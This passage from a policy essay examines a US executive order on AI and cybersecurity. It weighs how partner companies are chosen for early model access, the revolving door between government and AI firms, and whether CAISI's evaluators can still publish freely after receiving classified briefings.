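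The executive order also tries to bring security specialists into the government. It gave officials 60 days to expand the routes for joining through a programme called the US Tech Force. A specialist who had tested models at a company could help the NSA get higher scores from them, which former NSA staff now at the company can't do for the agency.

One objection to closer exchange is that it favours certain companies. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models. A security company on the list could fix its products weeks before its rivals. Hiring former officials adds to the concern, since volunteers who maintain open-source software can't do the same. OpenAI said it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, in November partly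 to help its teams understand what national security institutions need. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, cites a professor who saw a possible conflict of interest. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would address part of the problem.

Companies may also come to depend on the agencies. A developer that relies on the NSA for warnings has a reason not to criticise the agency's tests in public. The Next Web noted that Anthropic promised to join the clearinghouse just after its dispute with the administration over foreign access to its models. The timing makes it harder to tell how voluntary such promises are, though it doesn't prove that officials pressured the company.

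The most important objection for public knowledge is that civilian evaluators may learn things they can't publish. If officials tell CAISI's cyber team about the unit that can't reach control equipment, and the team later publishes a test of that step, it may have to show that the idea came from public sources or let an agency read the paper first. Every briefing could make more of the team's work subject to review. CAISI could keep two teams, one that receives secrets and one that doesn't, and let the second publish freely. That would be difficult on $10 million a year, but a large difference between the two teams' results would directly measure what the secrets had added.
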